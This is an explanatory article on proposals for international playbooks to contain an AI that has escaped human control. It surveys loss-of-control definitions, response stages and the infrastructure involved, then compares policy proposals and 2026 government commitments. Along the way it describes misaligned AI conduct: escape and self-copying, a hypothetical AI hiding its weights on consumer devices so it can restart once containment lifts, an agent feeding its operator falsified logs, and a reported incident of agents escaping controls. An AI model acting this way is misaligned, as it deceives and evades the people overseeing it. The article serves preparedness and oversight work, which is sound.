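# Proposals for pre-authorized international playbooks to contain a rogue AI

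## What a pre-authorized containment playbook is

A pre-authorized containment playbook is a written plan for stopping an artificial intelligence (AI) system that has escaped human control. Governments, AI developers and the companies that run the internet would agree on it before any incident. It sets out what condition triggers the plan, who decides whether that condition has been met, what they may order, who carries out the order and when the order ends. "Pre-authorized" means that a named party may take a specified measure once a stated condition is met, without seeking further approval.

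Advocates want these decisions made beforehand because an incident could unfold while officials in several countries were still working out who may do what. Some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions, as Gruetzemacher noted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). Truby argues in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* that the first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure, so governments need a way to act before investigators are certain of the cause, which they may never be.

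### Rogue AI and loss of control

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside anyone's control in ways its developers and users did not intend. Such a system can create a more serious situation called loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, defines as a scenario in which at least one general-purpose AI system is running with nobody in control of it, and getting that control back would be "either extremely costly or impossible". This would require an AI capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the access to do harm. The definition mainly concerns AI that actively undermines control. People could also lose control gradually, over years, as a society relied on AI for more and more of its decisions, but a containment order would do little about that because there would be no server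 to isolate.

When a criminal uses an AI to break into a bank, or a system malfunctions, the authorities can order the system's owner to act. Rogue AI needs its own plan because the owner is missing or has no power to comply. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to distinguish rogue AI from misuse and malfunction.

Other definitions of loss of control are wider or narrower. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) require only that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI adequately, with potentially catastrophic results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and includes cases where people give control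 away. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety research company Apollo Research, found no common definition in the literature and proposed three degrees instead. "Deviation" covers events that are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control covers those that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost, and "strict" loss of control covers permanent ones, such as human extinction.

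A playbook applies to the bounded range of cases, where control can still be regained. Gruetzemacher divides the international report's definition in the same way: where regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless and only hardening infrastructure beforehand helps, but extremely costly cases call for a plan. How costly it is to regain control becomes clear only after somebody has tried, so an official who suspects a loss of control cannot apply that definition directly. A playbook therefore needs conditions that people can observe at the time.

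Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable it. Five months later, in July 2026, AI agents escaped OpenAI's intended controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. An October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), still rated the plausibility of loss-of-control scenarios as weak. It nonetheless supports continued monitoring and argues that clearer concepts and better measurement would make both overreaction and inaction less likely.

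### The stages of response

Gruetzemacher adapts a sequence of stages from cybersecurity to AI. In detection, somebody notices that something is wrong. In confirmation, which he calls verification, investigators establish that the incident is real and that an uncontrolled AI is its cause. Containment stops the AI from spreading and acting, without necessarily removing it. Neutralization removes it, so that it cannot resume when containment ends. Recovery restores what the incident and the response damaged.

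Real incidents don't divide neatly into phases. The American standards agency NIST once drew incident response as a cycle of separate phases. Its *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced that cycle with functions that run through all of an organization's security work, because incidents that used to end within a day or two now often take weeks or months to recover from. If an AI were spreading, some responders would begin containing it while others were still confirming the cause.

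A containment playbook covers the stage between detecting a rogue AI through monitoring and repairing the damage, such as rebuilding a hospital's records, including when that stage begins and ends. It must therefore specify how much confirmation is needed to start. One existing model is the *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which sets out standard procedures for federal civilian agencies. These procedures apply to confirmed malicious activity when officials have declared a major incident or cannot yet reasonably rule one out. Agencies must therefore confirm the activity, but not its full seriousness, before using them.

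Neutralization marks the other boundary of containment. Gruetzemacher argues that lifting containment before neutralizing the AI would return the world to where it was before anyone acted. He imagines an AI that splits its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) across many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that reads the news and restarts the model when governments seem to be relaxing their measures. This hypothetical system would be slow and hard to build, but it shows why a network going quiet is poor evidence that the danger has passed.

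### The infrastructure

AI models run on chips in data centers, large buildings full of servers. Some developers own their data centers. Others rent computing power by the hour from cloud companies, which may know a customer only by an account and a payment card. In colocation centers, customers install their own machines and rent the space, power and connections. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so, as Colgan and colleagues observe, the sites that could host a rogue copy are more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have produced it.

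A server reaches the rest of the world through carriers, the companies that move traffic between networks. Every machine on the public internet has a numeric address, and routing relies on each network announcing to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. If all the neighbours stop accepting a network's announcements, traffic no longer reaches it. Many networks exchange traffic directly at shared facilities called exchange points. The domain name system is a directory that translates readable names into numeric addresses. Deleting a name cuts off anyone who looks it up, but not a program that already has the address.

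Most of this equipment belongs to private companies, and no single company can see or stop everything. To isolate one data center through the network, the authorities would have to reach every company that gives it a path, and Colgan and colleagues warn that any missed path is a problem.

### A case in three countries

Suppose a cloud company finds what looks like a copy of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, on servers it has rented out. Within a day, cloud companies in two other countries find the same thing. The developer did not put the copies there and has no access to the servers, so it cannot switch the copies off. Nobody can trace the accounts paying for the servers to a person. Nobody is sure who started the copies. The model may have copied itself out of the developer's systems, thieves may have stolen the weights, or a licensed customer may have run a careless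 experiment under false names. Nobody has reported any harm yet.

Colgan and colleagues work through a related scenario inside the United States. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation center. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospital systems and utilities, and sends the firm falsified logs so that the firm's monitoring shows nothing. This scenario is further along and more obviously dangerous than the three-country case, but it is easier in one respect because the agent belongs to a known firm in a single jurisdiction.

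### The five parts

The trigger is the condition that starts a step of the playbook. In the three-country case, it might be that copies of the AI outside the developer's control are on servers in more than one country, even if they have done no damage. Developers and governments have not settled such conditions. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response.

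Unless the system is fully automatic, the playbook also names a decision-maker who judges whether the trigger condition has been met and gives the order. The developer knows the model best but has a stake in the decision. Each of the three governments has authority only over the servers on its own soil. Truby proposes that a global coordinator, named in advance, quickly convene the governments and their experts, but convening people is a smaller power than ordering a cloud company to disconnect its customer.

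The measure is the action the decision-maker may order, and it can be narrow or very broad. According to *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a network operator can block a single address or cut the connections between many, and a data center can disconnect one chip or shut down altogether. For the suspicious copies, suspending the accounts and cutting the servers off from the network while preserving their disks would cause far less collateral damage than closing three data centers.

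Someone must then carry out the measure, and it is often not the AI's developer. Feldgoise and colleagues call this party the "intervention owner", the organization with technical control over the mechanism. Here the intervention owners are three cloud companies. A workable playbook would include the phone number of someone at each company who can act at night, and an assurance that obeying the order will not expose the company to a lawsuit from its customer.

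The last part is release, the decision to lift the measure and the conditions for doing so. If the copies turn out to belong to a careless customer, release could follow within hours. If the model copied itself, the decision-maker needs some reason to believe that no other copies lie dormant elsewhere. Gruetzemacher suggests first bringing systems back in a diagnostic "safe mode". The only surefire method he names is leaving some or all of the containment in place indefinitely, which he doubts anyone would choose short of an existential catastrophe. If a playbook doesn't cover release, the measures may therefore be lifted too early or never.

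### Reports, off switches, diplomacy and treaties

Incident reporting passes on information but doesn't authorize anyone to act, and it tends to start late. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested their own escalation criteria against ten AI incidents. They also analysed the design of current reporting rules and found that the European Union's AI Act and California's law SB 53 in most cases require a report only after actual harm. Under SB 53, even the theft or escape of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Three sets of unexplained copies that have hurt no one might not trigger a mandatory report, let alone an order.

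A containment playbook is an agreement about how to use mechanisms such as an off switch. Axios points out that no single button can shut down a strong AI system, because it runs across many machines. Even a working switch would not settle who may use it and on what evidence. Settling who decides is not enough either. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on that question while neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. They conclude that American officials who had decided to cut a rogue system's electricity could not do so both quickly and lawfully. OpenAI has a pre-authorized internal procedure that covers both the decision and how to carry it out, but only for the company's own systems. Axios reports that when an automated monitor alerts staff to a dangerous-looking agent, the responders are to pause its activity unless they identify a false alarm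 within 30 minutes.

Governments could also wait until a crisis begins, then call one another and improvise. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks and modular agreements so that diplomats need not start from scratch, though states would still have to accept any treaty. Its other proposal is closer to a playbook. International organizations would have tools that they can use within their existing mandates, and crossing a red line agreed in advance would activate them. Chatham House adds that settling coordination protocols before a crisis may keep it from leading to a series of worse ones.

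A treaty that halts AI development would prevent certain systems from being built, whereas a containment playbook leaves development lawful and applies to a particular system that has already escaped control. A government could support either without the other. Not every document described as a playbook contains orders of this kind. The one by Stix and colleagues is mostly advice on where to deploy AI systems and how few tools and permissions to give them, so that there is less to contain.

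## Who has proposed international playbooks and what they ask for

Scientists, think tanks and safety organizations have proposed that governments prepare together for an AI emergency. The best-known proposal is a statement that Western and Chinese AI scientists signed in Venice in 2024. Since then, researchers at RAND, Apollo Research, the London policy institute Chatham House and The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, have published longer reports. Most of these proposals call for a playbook but leave its contents to later negotiation. Their main recommendations would not give any international body the power to order a cloud company or telecom carrier to act. Chatham House comes closest to pre-authorization with its idea of national emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions set in advance.

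### The scientists' statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings where senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere agree on a joint statement about AI risk. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first in October 2023, according to the organizers' history, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines, limits that no AI system should cross. They wanted to ban the development of systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

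*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) recounts that the Venice meeting that September was about enforcing those red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks each state to first create an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory. These authorities would then write a global contingency plan together. Under "emergency preparedness agreements", they would also commit to registering models, reporting incidents, and setting tripwires. An international body would bring the authorities together and ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures. States could pressure one another to comply by making access to their markets depend on it.

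A register and a reporting system would help in the first hours of the three-country case, because officials would know which developer to call and which foreign authorities to warn. The tripwires are the closest the statement comes to a trigger, but the signatories did not say what would trip them or what would happen next. They were more specific about "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A developer whose model passed one would have to test it more rigorously and make a stronger case that it was safe. These thresholds apply to a model that is still under its developer's control.

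The statement also mentions automatic checks that would safely shut down a model running outside the environment it was designed for, as an escaped copy would be. But someone who stole the weights, or an AI that controlled its own servers, could run the model without the checks.

About thirty people signed the statement, including Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Other signatories include Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing; Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's media and technology regulator; Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI; and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic. They signed as individuals, so the statement doesn't bind any government or company, but it shows that prominent Chinese and Western experts could agree on the same text. Nobody from a carrier or a large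 cloud company signed, although such companies would have to carry out much of any containment plan. Zhang, one of the founders of IDAIS, has said that many governments, including China's, have used its statements as references in forming policy, but a government can do this without preparing for an emergency.

The next dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, produced a stronger warning. Its signatories wrote that some AI systems already showed both the capability and the propensity to undermine their creators' control. They asked that developers be required to demonstrate that their systems are safe, with monitoring before and after release; that countries agree on red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards; and that researchers develop systems that are safe by design. In a passage that Stix and colleagues quote, the statement describes loss of control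 as AI systems operating outside anyone's control and "posing catastrophic and existential risks". This strengthened the argument for a contingency plan, but the three requests are mainly about preventing an escape.

At the fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, the scientists turned to a more immediate danger, warning that non-state groups with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The declaration covers AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, and mentions loss of control among the broader challenges. Some of its priorities, such as protecting critical infrastructure, would also help against a rogue AI.

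### What would start a response

Somani and colleagues at RAND found no clear thresholds for an emergency response, and they give several reasons why thresholds are hard to set. Experts disagree about which capabilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs matter most. Developers do most of the checking themselves, with little independent validation, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. If a developer has published a model's weights, other people can run and modify the model without anyone monitoring them. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, in effect asking them to design a trigger. They also recommend that governments improve the tracking of computing resources. A few months later, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology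 took up the question of warning signs in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026).

Stix and colleagues come closer to a measurable threshold. They took 12 loss-of-control scenarios from the literature and placed them on scales of severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), using economic damage as a proxy for both. Their mildest category, deviation, covers events too small to reach the economic threshold that US agencies use to identify national-level events. They warn that none of the boundaries is exact. Even exact boundaries would work better for classifying an event afterward than for starting a response, because the copies in the three-country case have not yet caused any economic damage.

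A trigger that doesn't depend on damage can avoid this problem. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) describes one for use within a single country. Before deploying a frontier system, its provider would write a "national security case" explaining why the system does not endanger national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident. The provider would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, so that the agency could coordinate emergency containment if appropriate. If a developer had claimed that its weights were secure, for example, it would have to report the discovery of unexplained copies abroad even if they had done no damage. However, the agency would still have to decide whether to act, and an AI that was already spreading could spread further in the 24 hours allowed for notification.

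In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose common criteria for moving an incident from national to international handling, but deliberately leave each state free to choose its response.

Chatham House would use red lines as triggers, but crossing one might lead only to a report. Its example is a protocol for reporting threats when somebody uses AI to design a biological weapon.

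Other campaigners use "red lines" mainly to mean prohibitions. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments for an international agreement on clear and verifiable red lines. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), experts at a meeting that December discussed possible red lines in seven areas, including loss of control and AI that autonomously controls critical infrastructure. In the three-country case, a ban on self-copying AI would make it clear that something had gone wrong, but it would not specify how the three cloud companies should respond.

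### Who would decide

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Chatham House and The Future Society disagree about how large a role these institutes should have in a crisis.

Chatham House wants to give AI safety institutes formal crisis-response roles. The institutes already have agreements with the leading developers that give them access other institutions lack, and they work with one another on testing. Their international network could host rapid-response teams to diagnose threats and help coordinate the response across borders. Chatham House would begin with countries that already trust one another enough to share intelligence, such as members of the EU, the G7 or the Five Eyes alliance.

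The case against giving the institutes enforcement powers comes from a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries, held in London in December 2025 as part of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* reports the main points, which had notable support but not consensus. Developers give the institutes early access voluntarily and might stop if the institutes could punish them. Regulators have the power to enforce rules but often lack the expertise to use it well. The recommendation was for institutes to provide technical advice and leave enforcement to regulators.

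The two positions are compatible if an institute judges whether the trigger condition has been met and another authority gives the order. That would use the institute's expertise without making it the body that shuts down a company's systems. Developers might still share less information with the institute if they knew its finding could lead directly to such an order.

A network of allies would also have nobody with authority over the servers in China, if China were one of the three countries in the example. Chatham House is pessimistic about including both the United States and China in a binding agreement. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrict its AI industry by treaty, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. The objection to inspections applies less strongly to containment, because a Chinese authority could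 disconnect a suspicious server without showing anybody what was on it. Other governments might then doubt that the AI was gone.

Somani and colleagues place more of the responsibility on developers, who would write escalation protocols and practise them regularly. Governments would consider making reports mandatory, protect employees who raise concerns, and improve coordination with other countries. This approach would work best when the developer still controls the system or knows where it is. The developer could alert the authorities to the copies on rented servers but could not shut those copies down.

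### What they could order

Chatham House gives the clearest list of powers. It proposes that governments prepare emergency regimes that activate automatically under predefined conditions. Officials could then demand data quickly, temporarily restrict operations, and open international channels for sharing intelligence and technical advice. Courts would set limits on these powers, and governments would have to be transparent about using them. The proposal has the basic form of pre-authorization because it includes a condition, a party and a type of measure, but each government would still have to define the condition and say which operations it could restrict. The powers would be domestic, so the international part of the response would begin with consultation.

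Both Chatham House and the Athens experts recommend circuit-breakers, measures that trip automatically at a preset limit. Chatham House's version trips when a model produces a dangerous output, such as a solution to the main technical problem that had prevented someone from carrying out a chemical attack. The version in The Future Society's recommendations halts a system when it exceeds a set risk threshold, much as stock exchanges suspend trading when prices move too sharply. Developers would build these mechanisms into systems they operate. The mechanisms could help prevent an escape or stop one in its first minutes, but the developer could not trip one on a copy running elsewhere.

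Somani and colleagues consider ordinary security tools such as firewalls and malware detection essential, but say they may not be enough against copies outside the developer's control. They warn that containment may also fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. They call for rapid, flexible measures and more research on containment methods. Their concern about late detection supports an early trigger, which would mean acting on weaker evidence.

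Stix and colleagues, whose advice is mostly preventive, ask organizations to examine a system's deployment context, "affordances" and permissions before using it. The deployment context includes whether the system will work somewhere high-stakes, such as a power grid, and whether a failure there could spread to other systems. Affordances are the resources and opportunities the system has to affect the world, and permissions are the actions it is authorized to take. For instance, an AI that schedules hospital appointments needs access to a calendar, but not an administrator's account on the hospital network.

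They also want emergency plans because they expect these precautions to come under growing pressure. Companies and governments have strong incentives to give more capable systems more access. The researchers argue that society will probably eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have or could acquire enough resources and permissions to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. The cause could be an AI with harmful goals or an ordinary malfunction. Since nobody can rule out malfunctions, completely solving the problem of harmful goals would not remove the danger. The researchers include "wide-reaching, easy-to-enact emergency response plans" in their list of safeguards for this state, but they do not write such a plan.

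### Halting development instead

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted an agreement with the specific numbers and institutions that most of the other proposals lack. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has a different purpose, however. It aims to stop anyone from building an AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to do so safely, which the researchers think could take decades.

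The United States and China would lead a coalition and form the first executive council, which could add other powerful states. The main limits concern the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. The coalition would prohibit training runs above a limit such as 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Because better algorithms could produce more capable models with the same computation, the coalition would also restrict some research.

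To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access. If a country or company broke the rules, coalition members would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could then disrupt the project by other means. The researchers also suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, which concern making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

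Such an agreement would help with containment because responders would know where most large groups of chips were and would already have inspectors in the buildings. But a rogue copy that could run on fewer than 16 chips could operate outside the monitored facilities. The draft also preserves access to existing AI applications, so a halt agreed today would leave in use models whose agents might escape, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Governments would still need a containment playbook for them.

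The MIRI researchers acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies endorsed a more limited step by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. That September, during the UN General Assembly, The Future Society joined two other organizations in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urges limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. The Future Society also advocates preparing for incidents.

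### How far the proposals authorize action

The table compares each group's main recommendations for the five parts of a playbook. MIRI's draft is in the last row because it applies to prohibited development, while the others deal at least partly with incidents.

| Proposal | Trigger | Decision-maker | Measure | Who carries it out | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Venice | Tripwires, undefined | National authorities, convened by an international body | A contingency plan, still to be written | Not specified | Not specified |
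| Somani and colleagues | Shared criteria, still to be agreed | Developers first, coordinating with governments | Rapid, flexible containment, still to be developed | Mainly developers | Not specified |
| Stix and colleagues | Degrees of severity and persistence, with rough boundaries | Not specified | Limits on access beforehand; emergency plans, still to be written | Organizations using AI | Not specified |
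| The Future Society, Athens experts | Explicit activation thresholds, still to be set | Governments and regulators, with defined leadership roles | Emergency powers; circuit-breakers | Regulators and companies | Not specified |
| Chatham House | Red lines and predefined conditions, still to be set | National governments | Data demands; temporary restrictions; model shutdowns | Companies, with expert teams | Restrictions are temporary, with no end conditions |
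| Scher and colleagues | Numerical limits on training and chips | US-China executive council | Bans, inspections, sanctions, disruption | Coalition states | Suggested safety conditions |

Only Chatham House and the Athens experts propose powers that a stated condition would activate, and neither group sets the condition. One difficulty, raised in the Athens discussion, is that existing laws do not settle whether reporting an incident should have automatic regulatory consequences or only add to the evidence a regulator considers. Automatic consequences would save time but could discourage companies from reporting, since disclosure already exposes them to lawsuits, bad publicity and closer scrutiny. A playbook that relied on developers to report their own escaped models would have to address this problem.

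Participants also disagreed about how much governments should require in advance. Some wanted companies to anticipate plausible incidents and prepare for them before deploying a system, since a few harms are irreversible. Others thought such requirements were speculative and burdensome, and preferred to add rules as incidents made them necessary. The Future Society recommends that, before releasing any high-risk system, major developers and deployers demonstrate that they can respond to an incident. Many organizations have response plans, but their staff may never have practised them or may have forgotten their training. Aviation and nuclear operators, by contrast, have to run regular exercises.

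International plans must also deal with differences in countries' laws and tolerance for risk. The Athens recommendations call for systems that can work together without identical rules. The Future Society developed the idea in a 2026 report on six "pillars" of cross-border infrastructure. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* announced the report and argues that existing mechanisms for sharing and responding to cross-border AI risks are inadequate. The Future Society's *International AI Governance* describes the organization's wider work as promoting common reporting, secure information sharing, early warning and coordinated response. The first three would help the three governments find out about one another's copies sooner. For a coordinated response, each government would also need the legal power to do its part.

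Chatham House recommends that diplomats draft off-the-shelf agreements in calm conditions, fixing their scope, main obligations and language. The agreements would rely where possible on existing enforcement mechanisms, and in a crisis states would choose the parts that matched it. States could leave the hardest questions about enforcement, sharing costs and limits on sovereignty until they were ready to approve the text. Chatham House cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, under which countries agreed to phase down a group of refrigerant gases. A draft had existed for years, so governments could agree faster once the politics changed.

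The Kigali example is good evidence that a prepared text can speed up diplomacy, but weak evidence for a plan that has to work within hours, because countries had time to negotiate and then phase down the gases gradually. Postponing questions of enforcement and sovereignty is also a particular problem for a containment playbook, because the three countries would need to know on the first day whether one government's warning obliges another to disconnect a server.

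## What governments and companies have already committed to

Most of the main commitments that governments and AI companies had made by December 2026 concern sharing information, such as a company reporting an incident to a regulator or one government warning another. A few concern shutting systems down, but only systems that the company making the promise still controls. None of these commitments obliges anyone to follow an international playbook for containing a rogue AI. China has written something closer to a full emergency plan, for domestic use.

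### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. The text, which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), explicitly mentions loss of control. It covers the evaluation of frontier models, the responsibilities of their developers, and warning systems.

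The signatories recognize the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyber and "AI control incidents", whether among companies, among governments, or between the two. The sharing would extend to "precursor signals of serious harm", so it could cover the unexplained copies in the three-country case, which have not hurt anyone. That is broader than the reporting rules in California and the EU, which Gomez and colleagues found mostly apply only after harm has occurred. But the signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and they did not define "timely", so a government that held back a warning for a week would not clearly have broken its commitment.

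Developers also promised fail-safe mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. This commitment does not cover copies of a model on servers that someone else has rented.

Government.nl lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies listed include Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The first reports gave totals of six countries and ten companies. The list may change again because the declaration remains open to new signatories, according to Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı (*Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, 2026).

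The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). No carrier signed either. OpenAI and Anthropic could still warn the governments that signed, even if the US government gave no warning. Microsoft runs one of the world's largest clouds, but the shutdown promise applies to it as a developer of models. It made no promise about what it would do if it found another company's model running on a customer's account.

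CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared risk limits. This matters for containment because without such limits the signatories have no common condition for starting a response. The Call also gives a modest role to the international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network would help make test results comparable between countries. Chatham House wanted it to host rapid-response teams.

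### The call for a UN framework

At an AI safety summit in Barbados two weeks later, on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. Reports of near misses would be useful to anyone writing a playbook, since there have been few real escapes to learn from.

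Guterres suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He repeated the call at the Security Council the next day and asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Most of these steps would come before an incident. The Barbados summit came a little closer to addressing emergencies. Its participants wanted institutions, especially those in the Global South, to improve how they handle AI risks, and they backed an international effort to keep frontier models under human control.

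The UN secretary-general cannot impose a framework on member states, and the most powerful of them, the United States, opposes global regulation that could constrain AI. President Donald Trump stated this position at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the same meeting, President Xi Jinping asked for the United States and China to coordinate on safety.

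### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a narrower agreement: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements side by side. The wording is almost identical, except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported.

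By mid-November the channel was still in development. Bessent said it would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving each country's models, but he gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting he highlighted a different result, an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

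A working channel would fill a gap, because neither country signed the Paris Call. If American officials found copies of a Chinese model attacking hospitals, they could ask Beijing about it before deciding that China was behind the attack. Bessent said that one purpose of the dialogue is to reduce misunderstandings. But the agreement covers notification, and does not commit a government that receives a notice to disconnect anything. Sending a notice about "each country's models" also requires knowing whose model it is. That would be known in the three-country case, where the copies look like a known frontier model, but perhaps not if thieves had altered the model.

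### The White House Accord

Trump and a group of AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on September 29. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes the accord as focused mainly on self-regulation. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

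The Accord covers Google and Meta, which did not join the Paris Call. An auditor might find out whether a company has ever rehearsed stopping a runaway agent outside working hours, and the standards could require such rehearsals. But auditors check a company's preparations and would have no role in an emergency. The deadlines do not apply to other companies' servers or other countries.

### Reporting deadlines

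Binding duties mainly concern reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large frontier developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. The limit falls to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues' *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

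In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage systemic risks. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents based on their severity. Zhang and colleagues note that under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This partly addresses the concern raised at the Athens Roundtable that companies will not report incidents because they fear the consequences.

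| Commitment | Event | Time allowed for the report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53, California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
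| Paris Call | Serious cyber and AI control incidents, precursor signals | "Timely", with no figure |
| US-China channel | Serious incident involving either country's models | "Prompt", with no figure |

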